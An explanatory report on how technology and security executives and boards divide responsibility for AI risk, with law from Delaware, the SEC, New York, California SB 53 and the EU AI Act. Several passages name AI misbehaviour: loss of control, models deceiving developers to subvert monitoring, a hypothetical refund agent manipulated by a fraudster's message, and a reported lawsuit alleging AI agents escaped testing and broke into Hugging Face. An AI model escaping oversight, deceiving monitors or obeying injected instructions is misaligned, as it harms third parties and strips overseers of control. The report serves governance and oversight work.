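# How technology and security chiefs set internal AI policy and inform boards about AI risk

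## The executives, the board and the risks they deal with

An internal AI policy is a company's binding rules on which AI its staff may build, buy or use, for what purposes and under which controls. Senior technology and security executives write much of it. They also explain to the company's board (the directors who supervise management) what could go wrong with these systems and how well the company could cope. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have managed other dangers this way for decades, and AI companies can borrow much of their vocabulary. The fit is imperfect, partly because a single AI system can affect payments, customer records, hiring and legal advice, and few executives below the chief executive run all of those.

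### Who does what

A chief technology officer (CTO) is responsible for the technology a company builds, and often for its research or engineering. The chief information officer (CIO) manages the systems the company runs on, such as customer databases, payroll and email. The chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting all of this from intruders, leaks and sabotage. The chief AI officer, the newest of these roles, decides where the company should use AI and has to show that the spending was worthwhile.

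Banks commonly have a chief risk officer (CRO). Under the Bank for International Settlements' *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, the CRO directs an independent department that identifies, assesses, monitors and reports every material risk. The CRO is responsible for that process, while others make the risky decisions. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should keep the same separation, because an executive working to a deadline is a poor judge of whether meeting it is safe.

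In practice, these roles are less clearly divided. In IT Brew's *A CIO, a CTO, and a CAIO walk into a conference room…*, Billy Hurley describes how three executives at the IT services firm Ensono split responsibility for one AI assistant that diagnoses computer faults. The CIO handled data security, the CTO handled the ticketing system and client portal, and the chief AI officer wrote the first version and its logic. The three meet weekly to coordinate the work. Sebastian Wernicke of the consultancy Oxera told Hurley that the roles overlap most in the infrastructure, computing budgets and software deployment systems that all three depend on.

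It is unclear exactly how common chief AI officers are. IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) found them at 76% of surveyed organisations, up from 26% a year earlier. Deloitte's *The Tech C-suite Reset* (2026), which surveyed 662 senior technology leaders, found them at between 19% and 37%, depending on the region. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. IBM surveyed chief executives and Deloitte surveyed technology leaders, and the two groups may well have counted different people as holding the job.

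Chief AI officers also have less power than their title suggests. Only 18% of the 1,667 AI leaders surveyed for IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) said they fully control AI investment decisions. There is also no agreement on whom they should report to. One chief AI officer told Fortune (2025) that he insisted on reporting to the chief operating officer so that the work would focus on outcomes rather than tools, while his counterpart at the software company Intuit reports to the CTO. Kučević, Leible and colleagues (2026), in *Do CAIOs Replace Traditional CIOs?*, concluded from interviews and a literature review that the new post complements the older ones. That is probably right, but it also adds another executive to decisions about AI.

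A bank might let an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) handle customer refunds. The CTO's engineers connect the agent to the payment system, the CIO's department runs the customer database it reads, and the CISO controls its passwords and permissions. An outside vendor made the underlying model, and the head of customer service requested the agent. If the agent then pays a fraudster who typed a cleverly worded complaint, each of these parties can blame someone else's part of the work.

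Deloitte argues that AI risk spans security, operations, data, compliance, vendors and finance, so no single department can manage all of it. In its survey, 63% of technology leaders said their reliance on vendors had grown over the past year, while only 11% counted legal, compliance and risk among the functions critical to their objectives. Hinton (2026) reports in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* that about one in six companies have no single executive accountable for governing AI.

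### How AI entered the CISO's job

Much of this unclaimed work has gradually moved to the CISO. In 2026, 49% of the organisations in Deloitte's survey had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. Part of the rise may be due to differences between the samples, since all of the 2026 respondents worked at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, and the 2023 survey had nearly twice as many respondents. When Deloitte asked what would define a CISO's success over the next two years, the most common answer, at 44%, was building security into innovation and AI projects. Only 5% of the respondents were CISOs, so the answers mostly reflect what their colleagues expect of them.

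CISOs describe an even larger change. Of the 650 questioned for Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 96% said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Splunk sells security software and has an interest in presenting CISOs as important, and the interviews date from July and August 2025 (Oxford Economics, *The CISO Report 2026*, 2026). Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports a survey in which CISOs held *primary* accountability for AI governance at only 7% of companies with revenues of $10 billion or more. The two figures are compatible, because a CISO can share responsibility for AI governance without being primarily accountable for it.

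Among the largest companies, 65% now have a head of AI security, though most combine the role with another leadership job. Fewer than 10% of companies with less than $10 billion in revenue have one.

CISOs have risen in rank as their workload has grown. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) gives results from 662 CISOs. At large enterprises, 47% held an executive-level title in 2025, up from 33% in 2023. But 64% still reported to the head of IT, whose systems they are supposed to criticise, and 52% said the scope of their job was no longer fully manageable. In Splunk's survey, 78% feared being held personally liable for a security incident, up from 56% a year earlier.

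Mark Weatherford, head of cybersecurity policy at the chip maker Nvidia, takes a narrower view of the job. He told a conference in October 2026 that a CISO rarely owns the business risk of using AI, but must interpret that risk and make sure the leadership knows who does own it (Poireault, 2026, *AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators*). The owner here is the person who runs the activity that creates the risk and must answer for managing it. For the refund agent, that would most naturally be the head of customer service.

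### What a board does

A board approves, questions and, if necessary, replaces management, but it does not run systems. The bank's directors might approve a limit on losses from automated refunds, ask how often the agent has paid out wrongly, and refuse to extend it to mortgages until that happens less often. They would leave management to choose the model and set its permissions.

Boards have considerable formal powers. An AI company's board can, for example, replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety, block a strategic partnership, or set up an ethics board (Schuett, 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*). In banks, under the BIS principles, the board or its risk committee also approves the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer (CRO), which gives the CRO some protection when reporting bad news. Most boards do the detailed work in an audit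 or risk committee. Directors also have legal duties, which vary by country.

The weak point in board oversight is the information boards receive. *The Three Lines Model*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, points out that board members typically meet a few times a year while doing other jobs. They therefore learn about the company mainly from the executives they are meant to supervise. Campos and colleagues add that managers at every level have reasons to pass good news upwards and hold bad news back, so even the top executives may see only a small fraction of what matters. Good questions from the board may therefore still get answers that were softened at lower levels.

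### Companies that build AI and companies that use it

The bank is a *deployer*, a company that uses AI systems, usually made by others, in its own work or products. A *frontier developer*, which trains the most capable general-purpose models, typically faces a different kind of decision. Suppose a developer has finished training a model that is much better than its last one at finding flaws in software. Releasing it would help defenders repair their systems but also help criminals break into them. The executives have to decide whether to release it, to whom and with which safeguards, and a mistake would mostly harm people outside the company.

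The everyday risks for deployers include data leaks, as when an employee pastes customer records into an outside chatbot. In Splunk's survey, 78% of CISOs named leaks as their top AI worry. *Shadow AI*, meaning tools that employees use without the company's approval, and plausible but false outputs ranked close behind. CISOs who already used generative AI were more likely to name leaks as the largest risk (85%) than those who did not (71%).

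Agents can also exceed their authority. The refund agent might pay above its limit, or change a customer's address by following instructions in a message. Deloitte argues that companies therefore need to control which systems each person or agent can access, when, and on whose behalf, and to decide in advance which actions need human approval.

Frontier developers face all of these risks, since they too have staff and customers, and they face three more. The first is theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The second is catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Campos and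 colleagues note that this could happen during training. If it did, a review held just before release would come too late.

### The three lines model

The most common way for companies to divide the work of managing risk is the three lines model. The first line is the people who run the business and manage the risks they create. The second line helps, monitors and challenges them. The third is internal audit, which tests the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to management. At the bank, the head of customer service runs the refund agent, the risk department checks that the agent's limits make sense, and internal auditors later check a sample of refunds to see whether the agent stayed within them.

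The three lines model emerged around 2000 and spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It was called "three lines of defense" until 2020, when the IIA dropped "of defense", reasoning that auditors advise as well as defend. In Schuett's version for an AI company, the CTO or chief scientist heads the first line, the CRO and the legal and compliance staff form the second, and internal audit is the third.

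The CISO is harder to place because the IIA counts information security among the second-line roles but also holds that anyone who sets policy and designs controls takes part in management's decisions. A CISO who writes the rules for AI agents and then checks whether people follow them does both first- and second-line work. The IIA allows this mix, but it requires internal audit to stay separate because auditors cannot give an independent opinion on work they helped to manage.

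In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but there is little evidence that it helps. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. The closest research covered internal audit alone. It included a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinationals in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That survey was small and measured only perceptions. Critics add that sharing responsibility among several people leaves no one really in charge, and that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. As of 2022, Schuett could find no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model. The case for it rests mostly on the plausible idea that someone other than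 the person who wants to launch should be checking.

### Risk tolerance and the two kinds of indicator

A company checks its risks against its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept, stated as a likelihood and a size of harm. The bank might accept ten wrong refunds a month, averaging $100 each. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of how large a risk is, such as the number of refunds the agent wrongly approves each month, counted before anyone checks them. A *key control indicator* is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of those wrong approvals that a second check catches.

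According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the agent wrongly approves 100 refunds a month, the check must catch 90% of them to stay within the bank's limit of ten. If the business grows and wrong approvals reach 200, a check that still catches 90% lets through twenty, which breaks the limit. The bank must then raise the catch rate to 95% or slow the agent down.

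In an example labelled as fictional, a frontier developer must hold its defences at a specified security level if its model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The test score is the risk indicator and the security level is the control indicator. If the company cannot reach that level, it must stop development until it can.

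Unlike the bank, which can count its wrong refunds, the laboratory has no comparable record, so it must break an imagined attack into steps and ask experts how likely each one is. Campos and colleagues suggest, for example, asking which tasks a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company rose by ten percentage points. They concede that linking test scores to real-world harm this way remains difficult.

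In aviation, where risk tolerances are mature, the US regulator sets the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance for AI too. In early 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind for itself. A developer without one still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it builds or leaves out, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell what that level is.

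## What the law requires of executives and directors

Lawmakers mostly let companies decide how much risk to take. They require executives and directors to oversee serious risks, report some of them, and not mislead people about them. Few of these duties come from laws about AI. Older rules on company directors and cybersecurity apply to many more companies than the new AI statutes do.

Some of the documents that companies cite most often are not legally binding. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also optional. US agencies increasingly expect their suppliers to follow the NIST framework, but ignoring it does not itself break the law.

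### Delaware's duty of oversight

Delaware's courts decide what directors owe to companies incorporated there, which include many large American companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The duty of oversight goes back to *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board’s Response to Red Flags* gives the two grounds on which shareholders can bring a claim: the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it, usually by ignoring *red flags* (signs of wrongdoing).

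The first ground might apply if the bank's directors had never arranged to hear anything about its AI systems. The second might apply if they had read several reports that the refund agent was illegally exposing customers' data and had done nothing.

For two decades, directors could defeat a claim on the first ground by pointing to almost any reporting system. Delaware's Supreme Court required more in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The company, Blue Bell Creameries, made almost only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about conditions in the plants, but the board had no committee responsible for food safety and its minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations in general. The court held that food safety was "mission critical"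 for such a company and that directors had to make a good-faith effort to oversee it themselves.

A frontier developer's directors would struggle to explain board minutes that never mentioned the safety of its models. The comparison is weaker for a deployer, such as a furniture chain with a customer-service chatbot. The chain has bigger risks, and a court would probably not consider the chatbot central to its business.

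Delaware judges are much more willing to find bad faith when directors tolerate lawbreaking than when they misjudge a business risk. In 2022 the state's Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the company and that reporting between a committee and the full board had been poor, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law or acted in bad faith. Until recently, most complaints about an AI developer's safety work would have failed for the same reason, because few laws told developers how to do it. California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A suit against a board that knowingly lets its company ignore its framework should therefore be harder to dismiss, because the board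 is tolerating a breach of statute.

The *Caremark* duty originally applied only to directors. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended it to officers, the senior managers who run the company day to day, in a case where shareholders accused a former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Court Holds Corporate Officers Owe Oversight Duty* notes that no Delaware court had held this before. According to the opinion, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), timely information reaches the board only if officers pass it on.

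An officer's oversight duty is narrower than a director's. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* (2023) describes it as covering red flags within the officer's own areas of responsibility. For a CISO, that would include repeated failures of the controls on an AI agent's passwords, but probably not a biased hiring model that human resources bought. Not every CISO is legally an officer, though more may be now that executive-level titles for CISOs are more common.

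These suits rarely succeed, because a board that tries to address a problem and fails is usually not liable. In the McDonald's case, for example, the same judge dismissed the whole lawsuit five weeks after the January opinion, including the claims against former officers (Simpson Thacher, 2023). The directors had responded to the warnings, and according to Paul Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* (2023), criticising the quality of their response was not enough to show bad faith.

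Procedural rules make these claims even harder to pursue. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must first persuade the court that the directors cannot fairly decide whether to sue. They must also give specific facts before they can demand internal emails or question witnesses. They get most of those facts by using a limited right to inspect company records, which a 2025 amendment largely confined to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations. Whether a case survives can therefore depend on what the minutes record about AI risk.

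The few suits that survive can be expensive. Boeing's directors settled one over two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* describes a revival of oversight claims after a long dormancy. Even so, a director who asks about the company's central risks, reads the answers and follows up on bad news faces little risk of liability under *Caremark*.

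### Cybersecurity rules that involve the board

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, adopted a rule on disclosing cyber risk. A company must describe in its annual report how the board oversees that risk, which committee is responsible, and how the committee learns about threats. It must also describe the managers in charge, their expertise, and whether they report to the board. If the company concludes that a cyber incident is *material*, meaning important to investors, it must disclose the incident within four business days of that conclusion.

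The SEC did not require companies to employ a CISO or to let the CISO meet the directors. A company with weak arrangements can comply by describing them accurately, although few boards would want to disclose them.

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) demands more from the banks, insurers and other financial firms that it licenses. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires the CISO to report in writing at least once a year to the "senior governing body", usually the board. The report covers the security programme, the material risks and the plans for fixing serious weaknesses. The CISO must report significant incidents sooner. The governing body must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, and must confirm that the programme has enough resources. Each April the CISO and the highest-ranking executive sign a statement that the firm materially complied during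 the previous year, or an admission that it did not. In October 2024 the DFS advised firms to include AI in the risk assessments that Part 500 already required, but it added no new duties.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers companies in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Article 20 requires their *management bodies*, the EU's term for boards and top executives, to approve the company's measures against cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must allow authorities to hold them liable for failures. For the most important companies, authorities can also seek to temporarily ban a chief executive from managing. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law and many were late, so a company working in several countries has to check each country's law.

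The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for information technology risks. That body must set the firm's tolerance for those risks and approve the policy on using outside technology suppliers. If the bank were in Frankfurt, its board could not leave decisions about the refund agent's vendor entirely to the CTO, at least where the agent supported an important function.

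None of these rules was written specifically for AI. They apply when an AI system leaks data, fails, or gives an intruder a way in, but they barely cover a chatbot that gives a customer harmful advice while working exactly as its engineers intended.

### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53; State of California, 2025), in force since January 2026, was the first American statute written for frontier developers. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

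A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it deals with *catastrophic risk*. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to incidents. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

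The company is then legally bound to follow its own framework, but it still chooses the thresholds, so it can make compliance easier by promising less. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The statute also requires a large developer's framework to cover the dangers of using models inside the company, even models the public never sees. These dangers include a model getting around the people or software overseeing it. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it makes of these dangers, normally every three months, and the office keeps the summary confidential.

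Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition of the term, theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers may therefore not have to report a break-in by AI agents that injures nobody.

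The most important provision for directors concerns whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations. It must give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with a director whom the employee accuses. Few other laws require companies to give their boards unfiltered warnings on a schedule. Directors who have read such a report would struggle to claim in an oversight suit that they were not warned.

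Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Legislators lowered the cap from $10 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. For a company just large enough to be covered by the law, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Public embarrassment and the risk that a violation will be used in other lawsuits probably matter more than the penalty.

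New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk lists the remaining differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must file a statement with New York's Department of Financial Services that identifies their owners, and must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. New York omitted whistleblower protections, so it does not require the quarterly reports to directors that California does.

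The DFS can also write further rules under the Act. It already requires banks to have their CISOs report to the board, and it could apply some of that experience to AI developers.

### Federal pre-emption and Colorado's repeal

Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

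Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. The first, proposed in June 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The second, a Senate draft from September, would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Pre-emption could thus leave developers with stricter duties than they have now. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, although a federal standard has become more likely. Developers should plan to comply with the state laws until a court or Congress removes them.

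State AI laws can change quickly. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was aimed at discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring and lending. A company could use its compliance with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a defence. Dhiman notes that Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in 2026. An internal policy that still cites the 2024 version is out of date, and the old defence may no longer be available.

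### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds companies that sell or use AI in the EU, including American ones. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and follow copyright rules. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four further duties for providers of the most powerful models: testing the models, assessing and reducing *systemic risks* (large-scale harms to the public), reporting serious incidents, and securing the models against theft and attack. A model is currently presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models.

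The Act does not explain in detail how to do any of this, so the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code asks companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk at each level of management. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the Code.

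The Act gives a "presumption of conformity" only to companies that follow formal European technical standards, meaning that regulators assume those companies comply. CSET overstates the effect of signing the code when it says that signatories get this presumption. Until the standards exist, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that declines must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In practice, signing makes dealing with the regulator easier, but a signatory can still break the law, and a company that refuses to sign has all the same duties.

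The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

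Most of a deployer's duties come from a different part of the Act, which covers *high-risk* uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the EU institutions agreed on a package called the Digital Omnibus. Dhiman reports that it delays the duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

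The bank's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but it would if the bank also used it to judge whether mortgage applicants were creditworthy. The delay gives the bank time to prepare, but some practices are already illegal, including most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026.

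### What happened to two security chiefs

Most of these penalties fall on companies. Two American cases explain why so many CISOs nevertheless worry about being held personally liable.

Joe Sullivan was chief security officer at Uber in November 2016, when hackers told the company that they had copied data on 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath ten days before. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Nobody told the Commission about the breach, which Uber's new chief executive disclosed a year later.

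In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. He was convicted even though one of Uber's lawyers had worked on the agreements. Being hacked was not itself a crime, and if Uber had told the Commission promptly, there would almost certainly have been no case against Sullivan.

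In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, for fraud over the company's public statements. It cited a statement on the company's website that described strong passwords and tight limits on access, while employees were describing serious weaknesses in both. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had disclosed the Russian attack, but let the claim about the website statement continue. The SEC dropped that remaining claim in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same matter. Brown paid nothing, and no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

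The candid reports by SolarWinds employees were a danger only because the company's website contradicted them, so a CISO would be mistaken to conclude that it is safer not to write problems down. A company can address the risk by having someone who knows the internal findings check every public claim about security. If a claim conflicts with the findings, the company can correct the claim or fix the weakness. The same applies to a frontier developer's published safety claims, because SB 53 now makes misleading statements unlawful.

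### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing what a state can do when a developer's internal practice doesn't seem to match its public claims. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He had served a subpoena in late September as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

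California Attorney General Bonta's central allegation in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was foreseeable. He says that OpenAI used a flawed environment, with safeguards deliberately removed, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses it of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure, and of withholding details from his investigators. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

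*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point has some merit, since the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI the same month. But evidence that competitors had the same problem makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

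The heading of Attorney General Bonta's complaint cites two older laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, rather than SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, he also wants it to repay money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. That amount is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. An order controlling how OpenAI tests new models could cost it far more than either penalty, because training those models is its business.

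Bonta sued OpenAI's companies but named no executives. In a June 2026 suit over harm to ChatGPT users, Florida's attorney general seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable.

### Duties and penalties

| Duty | Who bears it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee central risks and respond to red flags (Delaware) | Directors, and officers within their own areas | Damages to the company, if shareholders prove bad faith |
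| Describe cyber oversight annually; disclose material incidents within four business days (SEC) | Listed companies | SEC enforcement, including fines |
| Report to the governing body in writing at least yearly; sign the annual statement (New York, Part 500) | The CISO; the highest-ranking executive also signs | DFS fines on the firm |
| Approve and oversee cybersecurity measures; take training (NIS2, Article 20) | Management bodies in covered sectors | Company fines with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for *essential* entities, or €7 million or 1.4% for *important* ones; possible personal liability |
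| Take responsibility for technology risk and set its tolerance (DORA, Article 5) | Management bodies of EU financial firms | Set by each member state; can reach individuals |
| Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; share whistleblower reports with directors (SB 53) | Mostly large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the framework, reporting and disclosure rules; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation |
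| Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours (RAISE, from January 2027) | Mostly large frontier developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Test models, reduce systemic risk, report incidents and secure models (EU AI Act) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
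| Oversee, monitor and keep logs of high-risk systems (EU AI Act, from December 2027 for listed uses) | Deployers | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
| Avoid unfair or deceptive practices and public nuisances (California) | Businesses operating in the state | $2,500 per violation, repayment and court orders |
| Refrain from obstructing a federal investigation or concealing a felony | Every individual | Generally up to five years in prison for obstruction, three for concealment |

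## Deciding who is responsible for AI risk

Most laws on AI and cybersecurity place duties on the company and let it choose which executives carry them out. Many companies have put off that choice, but they should make it before writing any policy, because someone has to approve the rules, grant exceptions and shut down a system that breaks them.

### Who holds the job now

IANS, which sells security research and advice, and the executive search firm Artico Search surveyed more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff in 2025 and 2026. Only the CISOs, 514 of them, answered the questions about AI. Hinton reports that the executive with primary accountability for AI governance varied with the size of the company:

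| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | CIO |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said no single executive was accountable. Large companies were no more likely than small ones to have a single accountable executive.

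The CISO's share falls too steeply for chance to explain it. A small company may have no chief AI officer or chief risk officer, which leaves the CISO as the only senior person who deals with risk full-time. The ranking among the largest companies is much less certain, because there were only 73 answers and chief AI officers led CIOs by about three. A CIO or chief AI officer at the same companies might also have named someone else.

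Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the rest had a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. Other boards may still deal with AI through an audit or risk committee. Companies have moved faster on security. Even among those with revenue under $1 billion, 44% had a head of AI security, though only 6% had someone in that role with no other duties.

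### Four duties in the EU Code of Practice

Commitment 8 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers a more careful way to divide the work than naming one person. The Code is voluntary and covers only developers of the most powerful models, but a deployer can borrow the same division:

| Duty | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks | A board committee, such as risk or audit, or a suitable independent body |
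| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and carrying out risk assessments | At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run that work |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

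Risk owners can delegate parts of their responsibility to managers of particular products or research areas. These managers are the people who can change how the company trains a model, so it makes sense for them to be accountable for the risk.

The strictest condition is that the executive who supports and monitors them must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that may create systemic risk. Banks keep the same separation for their chief risk officers.

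A developer that follows the whole pattern is presumed to have defined responsibilities clearly. It may choose another structure, but it must then justify it. The Code relaxes the pattern for small and medium-sized companies. A single director can hold the oversight duty, and the terms for these companies omit the ban on combining monitoring with research.

Commitment 8 requires developers to give the people who hold these duties enough staff, money, information and computing power, as well as titles. A risk officer without the computing power to test a model has to accept the research team's results.

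### When the CISO reports to the CTO

Suppose the CTO of a large developer runs model training and the CISO reports to the CTO. Two weeks before a release, the CISO discovers that 300 engineers can copy the model's weights and wants to cut that number to 20. The change would delay the release by a month. The CTO, whose bonus depends on the release date, decides the change can wait.

The CTO is the right owner of this risk because the CTO controls the training work and can change who has access. But nobody is in a good position to challenge the decision. The CTO cannot also be the monitoring executive under the Code's pattern. The ban does not rule out the CISO, who does not run research, but the Code gives the monitoring duty to a member of top management, and a CISO who works under the CTO probably isn't one. Even a CISO in top management would be monitoring the person who sets the security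 budget and the CISO's pay. If the CTO also presents security matters to the board, the directors may never hear about the 300 engineers.

The CISO has a separate conflict of interest, which would remain no matter who the CISO reported to. The CISO designed the controls on the model weights, and so would be judging their own work if asked whether those controls are good enough.

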